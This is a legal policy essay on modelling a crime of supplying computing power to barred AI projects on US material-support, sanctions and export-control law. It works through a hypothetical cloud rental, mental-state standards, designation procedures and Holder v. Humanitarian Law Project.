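# Material-support and sanctions law as models for a crime of supplying computing power to barred AI projects

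## Computing power, its suppliers and the idea of a supply crime

Material-support law and sanctions law are US laws that punish people for supplying others. The material-support statutes make it a crime to give property or services of almost any kind to a terrorist organization or in support of a terrorist crime. Sanctions law forbids dealings with people, companies and countries that the government has put off limits. Export-control law, which is closely related, forbids sending certain goods and technology to certain destinations and users. Under all of these laws, the supplier commits its own offense, even if the recipient is abroad and is never tried.

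Two statutes and two agencies are central to US sanctions and export controls. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs and enforces US sanctions, most of which rest on IEEPA. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department standing power over exports of commercial technology with military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

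Some proposals for governing AI would apply the same design to compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, whether a developer owns the chips or rents them by the hour. Suppose a law, a sanction or an international agreement forbids anyone to supply a particular AI developer or training effort. A supply crime would punish anyone who provided that barred project with compute. The notes to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raise a similar option, banning countries outside the agreement from renting AI chips in member countries through the cloud. No general crime of supplying compute to a barred project appears to be in force, and it is unclear how much of the existing law would carry over to one.

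### From the chip to the developer

Training a large AI model means repeating a few mathematical operations, chiefly matrix multiplication, an enormous number of times. Developers do this on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), whose thousands of cores work in parallel. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the data centers that train advanced models contain tens of thousands of these chips. To work as one machine, the chips must constantly synchronize the numbers that training adjusts, so they need very fast links to each other, as well as unusual amounts of power and cooling. Someone who smuggled GPUs would still need all of this to build a training cluster.

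Several businesses stand between the chip factory and the AI developer. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces most of this chain. The "chip maker" is usually two companies, a designer such as Nvidia or AMD and a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. Server makers (Dell, Supermicro, Hewlett Packard) build the chips into servers and racks. A data-center operator runs the building, the power and the cooling. A cloud provider keeps the machines and rents out computing capacity over a network, commonly billing by the GPU-hour. The industry calls this service infrastructure as a service. Some leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their compute this way.

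Brokers and resellers also matter for a supply crime because they put distance between the machine and its user. A broker arranges a sale between a buyer and a seller. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* described an electric appliance company in eastern China that wanted 300 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules barred from sale in China. The company placed the $120 million order through a chip broker in Malaysia. A reseller rents a block of chips from a cloud provider and rents them on to customers whom the provider may never meet.

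One company often fills several of these roles, and outsiders such as lenders can have a role too. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that the British firm Nscale rented 2,304 chips at its data center in Norway to a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The subsidiary accounted for $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. The deal was reportedly legal, but Nscale's lender, Macquarie, required the firm to monitor how the subsidiary used the chips and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations". A private loan contract therefore already imposed something close to the duty that a supply crime would encourage.

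### Why lawmakers look to suppliers

A government that wants to stop a training run would ordinarily go after the developer. That works badly when the developer is abroad or cannot be identified. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* relayed Financial Times reporting that both companies had moved training of their latest language models to leased clusters in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The leases complied with the US rules of the time, and neither company's project was barred in the sense used here. But the arrangement shows the difficulty, because a US court has little power over a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou and somewhat more over a company leasing out the cluster if that company is American or depends on American chips.

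There are also few suppliers, at least near the top of the chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts one firm's share of the AI accelerator market at about 86 percent and TSMC's share of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, at roughly 90 percent. A regulator could monitor firms like these without a large staff.

Concentration is lower closer to the customer, though. In the same study, the three largest cloud companies hold 63 percent of cloud infrastructure, and the concentration index for that market is 1,410, compared with 8,100 for packaging. The rest of the market includes young firms whose owners are hard to identify. IBTimes UK reported in *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* that a California company with links to a Chinese parent became an Nvidia cloud partner about ten weeks after its incorporation. The research group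 C4ADS (2026) examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found a network of ultimate owners with possible ties to China. A barred project would probably look for compute among firms like these, which regulators know least about.

As precedents for using private firms as a checkpoint, Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must verify passengers and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks, which must identify customers and act against illicit payments. They argue that compute providers could do similar work by keeping records, verifying customers and cutting off those who break the rules, and they think this is technically feasible within limits. A provider already has billing records and basic data on how its hardware runs, which would likely let it tell large-scale training from other work and count the compute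 used. But it cannot see what data a customer trains on without access to the customer's code and data. Usage logs also don't show who is behind a reseller.

The supplier strategy has two weaknesses. First, it cannot stop a project that already owns its chips. According to Jacobs's sources, DeepSeek acquired enough Nvidia hardware before the latest bans to keep running full-scale training inside China. Second, customers can move. Heim and colleagues say that the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. Verification is a wider problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, but do not themselves provide a way to do so. For physical chips, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) accordingly recommends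 stronger and consistently enforced verification duties for intermediaries.

### A rental to test the law on

An invented transaction makes the legal differences easier to see. A US cloud firm rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 180 days to a reseller in Southeast Asia. The machines stay in the cloud firm's data center, and only access to them changes hands. The reseller passes the whole capacity to a barred project. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour the sums are:

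1,000 chips × 24 hours × 180 days = 4,320,000 chip-hours

4,320,000 chip-hours × $2 = $8,640,000, in six equal invoices of $1,440,000

The $2 is a round number used to simplify the arithmetic. Large cloud companies publish hourly prices, but big customers often negotiate contracts with private terms, as Carpinelli and colleagues note.

The rental is a plausible size. It is smaller than the Nscale deal, and much smaller than the clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot reportedly discussed leasing in Europe, mainly to run models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It still exceeds the level at which a November 2026 BIS rule on remote access can require a license, which is about 750 H100s by the estimate that The Vanguard USA (2026) relayed. Renting is also much cheaper than buying. The order that Liu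 described works out at $50,000 per chip, including servers, so 1,000 chips on those terms would cost about $50 million. The barred project in the example gets half a year's use for roughly a sixth of that.

### Committing an offense, aiding one, and what the supplier knew

Criminal law separates the person who commits an offense from the person who helps. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability, sets out the usual tests. Most ordinary criminal statutes require that the offender acted knowingly. For aiding and abetting, prosecutors typically have to go beyond knowledge and prove that the helper took an active step to further the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime and the intent that somebody carry it out.

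The distinction would matter for compute, judging by those tests. If Congress outlawed only the training run itself, the cloud firm would be at most a helper, and a prosecutor would have to show that it wanted the run to succeed. A firm that wanted only its $1.44 million every thirty days, and didn't care whether the run succeeded, would have a good defense. If US law does not reach the foreign developer, there might also be no crime for the firm to help with. A supply crime avoids both problems because it makes the rental itself the crime and the cloud firm the one who commits it.

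The drafter still has to decide what the supplier must have known. The possible standards can be ranked by how much the government must prove. The examples illustrate the definitions with variations on the same hypothetical rental.

| Mental state | What the government must show | The cloud firm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The supply took place; knowledge and intent are irrelevant | The firm checked the reseller carefully, the reseller lied, and the firm is liable anyway |
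| Negligence | The supplier took less care than a reasonable firm would | Nobody asked who would use the 1,000 chips, though a careful provider would have |
| Reason to know | Facts already in the supplier's hands would have led a reasonable person to the truth | The order file lists technical contacts at the barred project's own email domain, and no one drew the conclusion |
| Knowledge | The supplier was aware of the facts, even if it thought the deal lawful | The account manager reads a message naming the barred project as the user and keeps the cluster running |
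| Willfulness | The supplier also knew that the conduct was unlawful | Counsel warns that the rental is illegal, and executives renew it under another customer name |

The rungs overlap somewhat in practice. Courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge, so a sales director who believes that the reseller is probably fronting for the barred project, and tells the staff not to ask, can still be treated as knowing. Export-control law goes further in its definition of knowledge. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so the government need not show that the supplier was certain.

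The choice of fault standard matters more when a cloud firm sells through a reseller than when it sells directly, because the firm's ordinary records then omit the decisive fact, the identity of the user. Strict liability holds the cloud firm responsible for the reseller's lie, so the firm will investigate resellers or stop dealing with them, including honest ones. A willfulness standard leaves the public to bear the harm, since a firm that learns little about its users faces little risk of liability. The standards in between are meant to make the firm ask questions without making it liable for every lie a reseller tells.

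### Two texts that borrow existing penalties

Drafters have already begun to apply penalties from sanctions and export-control law to AI supply. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal to make US cloud firms verify their foreign customers takes its penalties from IEEPA. Senator Josh Hawley's bill S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, borrows from both IEEPA and ECRA. Hawley introduced it on January 29, 2025, shortly after a DeepSeek model release alarmed Washington. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists no amendments and no step beyond referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

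S. 321 contains three bans that bear on supply, each with its own mental state. The export ban covers AI technology sent to or within China, and its definition of technology expressly includes GPUs and cloud-computing services. Willful violations carry ECRA's criminal penalties. ECRA's civil penalties apply to "a person who violates" the ban, with no mental state named. The research ban applies to US persons who "intentionally" conduct AI research or development in China or with Chinese entities, or who aid and abet it. Violators face fines of up to $100 million for organizations and $1 million for individuals, and lose federal contracts and licenses. The investment ban applies to US persons who "knowingly" hold an interest in, or lend to, certain Chinese companies engaged in AI, and carries IEEPA's penalties.

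S. 321 may not cover the running example. The bill counts a cloud service as technology but keeps ECRA's meaning of "export", and BIS formerly advised that a firm providing computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It is therefore open to argument whether renting out a chip that never moves would violate the export ban. If the barred project were Chinese, the ban on aiding research might reach the cloud firm more directly, but only if the firm were proved to have acted intentionally. If the project were anywhere else, these bans would not cover the rental, because S. 321 sorts customers by their connection to China and has no list of barred projects.

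S. 321 is also extremely broad. "Technology" includes memory and hard drives made for AI use, and "artificial intelligence" includes any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which on a literal reading covers much ordinary software. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) called the bill a sweeping attempt to cut ties with China that risks damaging US technical dominance. For a supply crime aimed at particular projects, the bill is more useful as a model for borrowing penalties than for defining the forbidden act.

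## Supplying a barred organization versus supplying a barred purpose

S. 321 borrows its penalties from existing law but has no list of barred projects. The terrorism statutes define what a supplier must not support in several ways. Section 2339A of title 18 of the U.S. Code bars support for a purpose, committing certain crimes. Section 2339B bars support for organizations that the government has named, and section 832 bars support for a kind of weapons program. Anyone drafting a compute offense would have to choose among these designs or combine them.

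### Section 2339A: support for a crime

To convict under section 2339A, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- a person or company provided material support, or concealed or disguised its nature, location, source or ownership (attempts and conspiracies also count);
- the defendant knew or intended that someone would use the support to prepare or carry out a listed crime, or to conceal an escape after one.

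The listed crimes include bombings, attacks on aircraft and the use of weapons of mass destruction. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if anyone dies as a result. Doyle (2023) notes in *Terrorist Material Support*, a Congressional Research Service overview, that federal law generally holds a company liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. A cloud firm could therefore be liable for a crime committed by a single account manager.

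Section 2339A is easier to prove than ordinary aiding and abetting because it applies to a supplier "knowing or intending" the planned use. Knowledge is enough, so caring only about being paid is no defense. The section also bans concealing the source or ownership of the support, which is useful against intermediaries, but it does not mention concealing the recipient. A compute version should add the recipient, since that is what a reseller is most likely to hide.

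Congress passed section 2339A in 1994 as a small part of a large crime bill. The original text exempted humanitarian help to people not directly involved in the crimes. In 1996 Congress replaced that exemption with a narrower one for medicine and religious materials. It also removed a limit on investigations that a House committee thought had made the section ineffective. In 2001 Congress raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years.

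The 2004 amendment matters most for compute because it broadened the definition of material support. Until then, the definition was a list of examples ending in "other physical assets", and a defense lawyer could have argued that remote use of a chip was not on it. The definition now covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service". Read plainly, that includes cloud rental, which the export ban in S. 321 might not cover.

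### Section 2339B: support for a listed group

Section 2339B, the U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, uses the same definition of support. The prosecutor has to prove that:

- a person or company knowingly provided material support, or attempted or conspired to do so;
- the recipient was a foreign terrorist organization on the State Department's list;
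- the defendant knew that the organization was on the list, or knew that it engages or has engaged in terrorism or terrorist activity.

How the group uses the support is irrelevant. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that the government need not prove that the defendant intended to further the group's illegal activities.

A supplier who has never heard of the list can still be guilty if it knows what the group does, but the group must actually be on the list. In *United States v. Afshari* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained that helping an unlisted group does not violate section 2339B even if the group is terrorist in the ordinary sense of the word. The statute's definitions support the same reading. Doyle calls organizations that the accused knew to be engaged in terrorism "a second class of banned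 beneficiaries", which might wrongly suggest that the section also covers unlisted groups.

Congress created section 2339B in 1996 because it thought support for a terrorist group's lawful work also helps the group commit violence. It found such groups "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution facilitates that conduct. The House committee argued, in a report Doyle quotes, that money for a group's legitimate activities frees an equal sum for terrorism.

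The economic argument applies at least partly to compute. Suppose a barred project owns 1,000 chips and uses them to run an ordinary chatbot for paying customers. It could rent another 1,000 chips for the chatbot and use its own for forbidden training. A ban modeled on section 2339B would cover the rental, but one modeled on section 2339A would not, because the cloud firm would know only of a lawful use. Chips are less interchangeable than dollars, though, and freed chips scattered over several buildings might be little use for large-scale training.

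The maximum prison sentence under section 2339B was 10 years in 1996. Congress raised it to 15 years in 2001, with life imprisonment if a death results, and to 20 years in 2015. The statutory text on what the defendant must know dates from 2004. Doyle gives the maximum fine as $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is greater. A company's maximum fine therefore exceeds $500,000 once the gain exceeds $250,000, as it probably would on the $8.64 million rental in the running example.

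### How a group gets on the list, and how it gets off

Section 1189 of title 8 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of State designate an organization after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General. The Secretary of State must find that the organization is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and that its terrorism threatens U.S. nationals or U.S. national security.

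GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2015), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes the process in six steps:

1. State's counterterrorism bureau asks other agencies whether they object.
2. The bureau compiles a record of evidence, usually part classified and part public.
3. State's lawyers, the Justice Department and the Treasury review the record.
4. The Secretary of State decides.
5. State notifies Congress seven days before the designation.
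6. State publishes the designation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Until the Secretary decides, any of the agencies can place a "hold" on the designation for law-enforcement, diplomatic or intelligence reasons, and only the agency that placed the hold can lift it.

Criminal liability for suppliers begins on publication. The group gets no advance notice under the statute, and the Treasury can order US financial institutions to block the group's transactions as soon as Congress is notified.

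The group then has 30 days to challenge the designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit). The court can set the designation aside if, for example, it is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record. But the judges consider only the government's record, including classified material that the group may not see, and the designation stays in force during the challenge. The D.C. Circuit (1999) called the statute "unique" when it first reviewed designations under it, those of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State*, a later case in the same court, restated two limits from that ruling. Courts will not second-guess the finding that a group threatens US security, and a foreign group with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional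 right to due process.

A group that misses the 30-day deadline or loses in court must wait two years from its designation before it can petition the Secretary to revoke it. The petition must show that circumstances have changed, and the Secretary has 180 days to answer. If nobody petitions, the Secretary reviews the designation after five years, and no court can examine the result.

Someone on trial for supporting a designated group can't contest the designation. In *Afshari*, prosecutors charged several people with collecting money at Los Angeles airport for a "Committee for Human Rights" and wiring it to the MEK. According to the indictment, an MEK leader had told them about the designation on a conference call and asked them to keep giving. The defendants argued that due process entitled them to dispute whether the MEK belonged on the list. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the crime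 is supporting a listed group, whether or not the government was right to list it. The MEK itself could challenge the designation in court and had done so repeatedly. The judges also relied on one of their export-control precedents, in which a defendant could not dispute the government's decision to put an item on the control list.

### Section 832: support for a weapons program

Section 832 of the U.S. Code, *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*, was enacted in 2004. It punishes anyone who willfully participates in, or knowingly provides material support to, a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons program of a "foreign terrorist power". The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. A foreign terrorist power is a designated terrorist organization or a country that the US government has designated a state sponsor of terrorism. Even a plan to develop, acquire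 or produce such weapons counts as a program.

This design falls between the other two. The government must have designated the country or group, but it doesn't have to name the program, and it may not know the program exists when the supplier helps it. Unlike section 2339B, section 832 doesn't specify what the defendant must know about the recipient. It uses only the word "knowingly", so courts must decide how much a supplier must understand about the program and whose it is.

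A person who knowingly equips somebody else to supply the weapons program can also be guilty under section 2339A, which covers support for almost every crime on the list of federal terrorism crimes. A 2004 amendment added section 832 to that list. A similar provision in a compute law would reach a supplier's own suppliers, such as a data-center operator that powers and cools a cloud firm's machines while knowing that they serve a barred program.

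### The three designs rewritten for compute

The wording below adapts each statute for illustration and does not come from any bill.

| Model | Compute version | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (2339A) | Whoever provides compute, or conceals its source, ownership or end user, knowing or intending its use to prepare or carry out a prohibited training run | A definition of a prohibited training run |
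| Organization (2339B) | Whoever knowingly provides compute to a listed AI developer, knowing of the listing or knowing that the developer conducts or has conducted prohibited training runs | The same definition, plus criteria, an agency and a procedure for the list |
| Program (832) | Whoever knowingly provides compute to a prohibited AI program of a listed country or developer | A definition of a prohibited program, and a list of countries or developers |

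Section 2339A, the model for barring a purpose, covers only support for certain other US crimes, and a foreign laboratory's training run might not be one. A compute version would work better if it defined the prohibited run by its features, such as its size and the lack of a license.

Of the three, the organization version looks easiest to prove. The prosecutor could show that the project is on the list with a page of the Federal Register, but in the running example would still have to show that the cloud firm knew who was behind the reseller. Under the purpose version, the prosecutor would also have to show what the project was doing with the chips and that the firm knew about it.

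A limit on the size of a run would help, because cloud firms can count the compute they sell. But a project can split its run. Suppose that the law prohibits unlicensed runs above 10²⁵ operations, and that each rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Both figures are assumptions. The rental would then supply:

1,000 chips × 15,552,000 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations

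That is under the limit. The project could then copy its half-trained model to an equal cluster at another cloud firm and exceed the limit there. Neither firm's own usage figures would reveal a prohibited run.

The available figures on terrorism cases also suggest that prosecutors prefer to charge support for a listed organization. Doyle quotes a 2020 law-review article by Francesca Laguardia, which relayed a Center on National Security finding that more than 66 percent of ISIS-related prosecutions used section 2339B. That figure is a share of prosecutions rather than convictions, and it covers one notorious group that was on the list. It is therefore little guide to how easily prosecutors could prove the same offense against a reseller's supplier.

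Attempt charges would make proof easier under any of the three versions. According to Doyle, a defendant can be convicted of an attempt under section 2339B even if the supposed terrorists were undercover agents. An investigator posing as a buyer for a barred project could presumably catch a chip broker in the same way.

A published list gives suppliers fair warning because they can check its names against their customer records. The purpose version gives them no names to check, so honest firms would depend on the definition of a prohibited run and on the rule that a supplier is guilty only if it knows or intends the prohibited use. If Congress weakened that rule to negligence, firms would have to investigate the work of every large customer. The program version names a country, but suppliers would still have to judge whether a private company's work is part of that country's program. A contract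 with the defense ministry would be strong evidence that it is, and a government grant would be much weaker evidence.

**New and renamed projects.** Timing is a serious weakness of the organization version. *Afshari* requires the group to have been on the list when the defendant supplied it. If the government listed the barred project on day 60 of the 180-day rental, the first 1,440,000 chip-hours would be lawful under this version and only the remaining 2,880,000 could be criminal. The purpose version would apply from the first day.

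It is hard to tell how quickly an agency could list an AI project. GAO counted 13 terrorist designations from 2012 to 2014, compared with 20 in 1997 alone, but its public report omits how long each one took because the State Department considered that information sensitive. Section 1189 has a faster procedure for groups that change their name, adopt an alias, merge, or dissolve and reappear. The Secretary can amend the existing designation without proving the original criteria again, although Congress still gets notice. The section does not specify whether the old designation covers the new name before the amendment. A compute law should settle that point, because forming a new company takes far less time than a six-month training run.

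The organization version is also the most dangerous for a developer that the government lists by mistake. The developer could lose its suppliers the day the listing was published and stay cut off while a court considered the case. If it missed the 30-day deadline, it might wait two and a half years for an answer to its first petition. Suppliers would have little reason to take its side, since they could not raise the mistake as a defense.

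The MEK's experience shows that courts can check designations, but slowly. The group lost its challenge to the 1997 designation, then won a ruling on the 1999 designation that made the State Department start again with better procedures. The department listed it again, and the group lost its next challenge. Secret evidence makes mistakes harder to find. The law-review comment *Blacklisting Foreign Terrorist Organizations* examines whether relying on classified material that a designated group cannot see is compatible with due process. By the end of 2014 the State Department had removed 10 of the 69 groups it had listed since 1997, but this does not measure how often it made mistakes, because a designation can also end when a group changes.

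A law that covered US developers would need stronger protections for the accused than section 1189 provides. That statute can limit an accused group's rights partly because it applies only to foreign organizations. An American AI company would have a much better constitutional claim to see the evidence and answer it before losing its compute.

The government can't list a project it hasn't discovered. The *Afshari* judges noted that the terrorism list then had only about 30 groups and that others very likely met the criteria. The purpose version covers suppliers to undiscovered projects, but only those who know what the compute is for. The people running a careful project will hide its purpose from suppliers, so this version would mainly catch insiders and intermediaries who help with the deception. The program version works better when the secret project belongs to a listed country, because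 suppliers already know to be careful with customers from that country. It doesn't cover secret projects in unlisted countries.

A list is probably the best basic rule for projects the government knows about, because ordinary firms can follow it. The purpose version would be worth adding to cover suppliers who knowingly help a project before the government lists it. The program version best fits an international agreement, where the main worry may be one government's hidden effort rather than a particular company.

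### A duty to hold and report

Section 2339B also imposes one duty only on financial institutions. If a bank becomes aware that it holds funds in which a foreign terrorist organization or its agent has an interest, it must keep them and report them to the Treasury. If it knowingly fails to do so, it faces a civil penalty of $50,000 per violation (the statutory figure, before any inflation adjustment) or twice the amount it should have kept, whichever is greater. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop an actual or expected violation of section 2339B by anyone.

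The duty begins when a bank becomes aware of terrorist money and does not by itself require the bank to search for it. Nscale's loan contract was stricter in that it required monitoring.

Data centers have no such duty under section 2339B, since the duty covers only "funds" held by financial institutions. If it were extended to them, a data center could not hold computing time the way a bank holds frozen money, because an unused hour is lost once it passes. A cloud firm could, however, suspend the customer's access and keep any prepaid money, stored code, usage records and saved copies of the partly trained model. A data-center operator that houses the customer's own machines could also refuse to release them. The saved model may be the most important item, because the project could use it to resume training elsewhere.

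The penalty would need a different basis, because the bank formula depends on how much of the customer's money the firm holds. Suppose the reseller in the running example has paid $1,440,000 in advance for the coming month, and the cloud firm discovers the barred project, refunds the money and tells no one. Under the bank formula, the penalty would be $2,880,000. If the reseller paid in arrears, the firm would have no funds to hold, and the penalty would fall to $50,000, about 3.5 percent of one month's invoice. Twice the value of the whole contract would be a more consistent measure, at $17,280,000 in either case.

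A hold could also harm a reseller's other customers. Several customers may share a reseller's cluster, and a cloud firm that cannot tell their work apart would have to stop all of it or let the barred project continue. The law could reduce the harm by allowing the firm to release work that a customer proves is its own.

Banks hold little money under terrorism designations. GAO reported that by 2013 the Treasury had blocked about $22 million relating to 7 of the 59 listed groups. A terrorist group can keep its money out of US banks. A barred project could likewise avoid data centers that have a duty to report, but it would have fewer alternatives, given what a large training cluster needs.

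## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project and the knowledge it requires

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could punish teaching and advice meant to help a listed group only with lawful work. The government won 6–3 on June 21, 2010 (SCOTUSblog, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*). The most useful part of the decision for a law on computing power is its treatment of what a supplier must know. Its free-speech reasoning probably matters less for renting out machines than for engineers' advice to customers, and the Court declined to extend that reasoning to domestic organizations.

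### Two armed groups and twelve years of litigation

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (Roberts, 2010) began in 1998, when two US citizens and six US organizations sued the government. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human-rights organization, and its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge, wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which sought an independent Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey. A Tamil physician and five nonprofits wanted to help the Tamil Tigers, who sought an independent state in Sri Lanka. The State Department had listed both groups in 1997. According to the government's evidence, more than 22,000 people had died in the PKK's insurgency, and a Tamil Tiger truck bomb had killed 100 people in Colombo in 1996.

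The plaintiffs originally wanted to give money and goods as well. By 2010 they were asking only for permission to:

- train PKK members to use humanitarian and international law to settle disputes peacefully;
- teach them to petition the United Nations and similar bodies for relief;
- engage in political advocacy for Kurds in Turkey and Tamils in Sri Lanka.

They had also planned to help the Tigers claim tsunami aid and negotiate peace, but the Tigers' military defeat had overtaken those plans.

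The lower courts agreed with the plaintiffs that parts of the statute were too vague, but rejected their argument that it violated freedom of speech or association. A federal district court in California stopped the government from enforcing the bans on providing "training" and "personnel" against them, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2000. Congress added "expert advice or assistance" to the statute in 2001, which led to a second suit. In December 2004, three days after a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges had reheard the first suit, Congress added "service", defined several disputed terms and specified what a defendant must know. The Ninth Circuit then accepted "personnel" as clear enough, but still found "training", "service" and part of "expert advice or assistance" too vague. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

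No prosecutor had charged the plaintiffs, but the Court heard their case because they faced a credible threat of prosecution. The government had charged about 150 people under section 2339B and did not rule out charging these plaintiffs. A cloud firm could probably bring the same kind of suit over a planned rental, but it would have to describe the rental in detail. The Court refused to rule on the plaintiffs' advocacy plans because they were too general.

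### Knowledge of who the customer is

The plaintiffs argued that the government should have to prove intent to further a group's illegal activities, at least when the support is speech. Roberts rejected this because Congress required only knowledge that the group was listed or engaged in terrorism. Sections 2339A and 2339C, the latter on financing terrorism, refer instead to the crimes that the support will serve. The Department of Justice's brief, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Proj./Humanitarian Law Proj. v. Holder*, adds that some courts had read an intent requirement into section 2339B before 2004 and that Congress amended the section to settle the disagreement.

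The plaintiffs relied most heavily on *Scales v. United States* (1961). Under that decision, a member of a group advocating the violent overthrow of the government was guilty only if he knew of the advocacy and intended to bring about the overthrow. Roberts answered that section 2339B leaves people free to join a listed group and punishes only those who give it support.

Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, proposed a narrower reading for speech and association. The government would have to show that the defendant knew or intended that the activity would assist terrorism. It would be enough that the defendant was aware of a significant likelihood of this or was willfully blind to it. He based this reading partly on the word "material", which he took to mean important to the group's terrorist ends. The majority replied that he was applying the standard of section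 2339A to a section that Congress had worded differently.

The table applies the three standards to the running example, assuming that the barred project is on a list and that the law forbids certain training runs.

| The cloud firm's state of mind | Knowledge of status (the majority) | Knowledge of the harmful use (close to Breyer's test) | Intent to further it (the plaintiffs) |
|---|---|---|---|
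| Knows the user is the listed project but believes that it is only running a chatbot | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knows that the project is training a forbidden model, but wants only to be paid | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Knows this and wants the run to succeed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Honestly believes the reseller's story about a different user | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

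The top row shows the practical advantage of the majority's rule, which is that a cloud firm cannot use a project's assurances about what it will do with the chips as a defense. Such assurances are easy to give and hard for the firm to check.

The bottom row shows the rule's limit. Fertig knew whom he wanted to teach, so the Court did not need to consider a supplier whose customer hides the real recipient. The plaintiffs asked whether a relationship "through an intermediary" could count as a service to a listed group, but Roberts called such questions "entirely hypothetical" and left them open. The government's brief said that a service requires a direct relationship with the group. A cloud firm that dealt only with a reseller could quote that passage in its defense, even if it knew who was behind the reseller. A compute statute should therefore expressly cover compute provided "directly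 or indirectly".

### Clear words and coordinated services

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if a person of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it forbids. The plaintiffs raised borderline cases, such as whether teaching a geography course would be "training", but the Court considered only their actual plans. The statute defines training as teaching that imparts a "specific skill", which includes teaching the PKK to petition the United Nations. The plaintiffs had themselves used the words "training" and "expert advice" to describe their plans. Roberts contrasted these terms with words such as "annoying" and "indecent". The Court had struck down laws that used those words because their application depends wholly on subjective judgment. He also noted that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness. Breyer agreed that the statute was not too vague.

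If the statute covered "computing capacity", a firm that knowingly rented a large cluster to a listed project would be unlikely to succeed with a vagueness defense. It could not defend itself by pointing to harder cases, such as a university that lets a visiting researcher use a few chips. The purpose version of a compute crime would be more open to a vagueness challenge, because it would have to define the prohibited training run. A ban on training "dangerous" AI would invite the objection that succeeded against laws using the word "annoying", but a limit stated as a number of operations would avoid it.

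Roberts also narrowed the statute by reading "service" to cover only work done in coordination with a listed group or at its direction. Independent advocacy is not covered, even if it benefits the group. He relied on the dictionary, on the phrase "to a foreign terrorist organization" and on a provision under which the ban on supplying personnel already exempts people who act entirely independently of the group.

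Renting out compute is coordinated almost by definition, since the customer chooses the machines and dates and receives a login. Writing an article defending a barred project would be independent, and publishing free training software that the project later downloads probably would be too. A cloud engineer who adapts the same software to the project's cluster at its request would be providing a service.

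### Why the ban on teaching survived

Neither side got the free-speech test it wanted. The Justice Department argued that section 2339B regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Courts review such laws under intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test that requires a law to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court disagreed with the Department because the plaintiffs' liability depended on what they said to the PKK. Teaching the group a specific skill would be a crime, but conveying only general knowledge would not. The Court therefore applied a "more demanding" standard but did not define it further. It also rejected the plaintiffs' claim that Congress had banned pure political speech, since they could say whatever they liked about the two groups as long as they acted independently of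 them.

The majority upheld the ban because it accepted that even peaceful help can promote terrorism. It reasoned that such help frees other resources for violence, lends a group legitimacy that makes recruiting and fundraising easier, and strains relations with allies such as Turkey, which was fighting the PKK. The Court relied largely on Congress's findings and on a State Department official's affidavit saying that terrorist groups keep no "firewalls" between their lawful and violent work. Roberts held that judges should respect such conclusions on national security even without proof of every link. He added that the PKK might use peace talks to buy time, and that the "relief" it learned to seek could include money.

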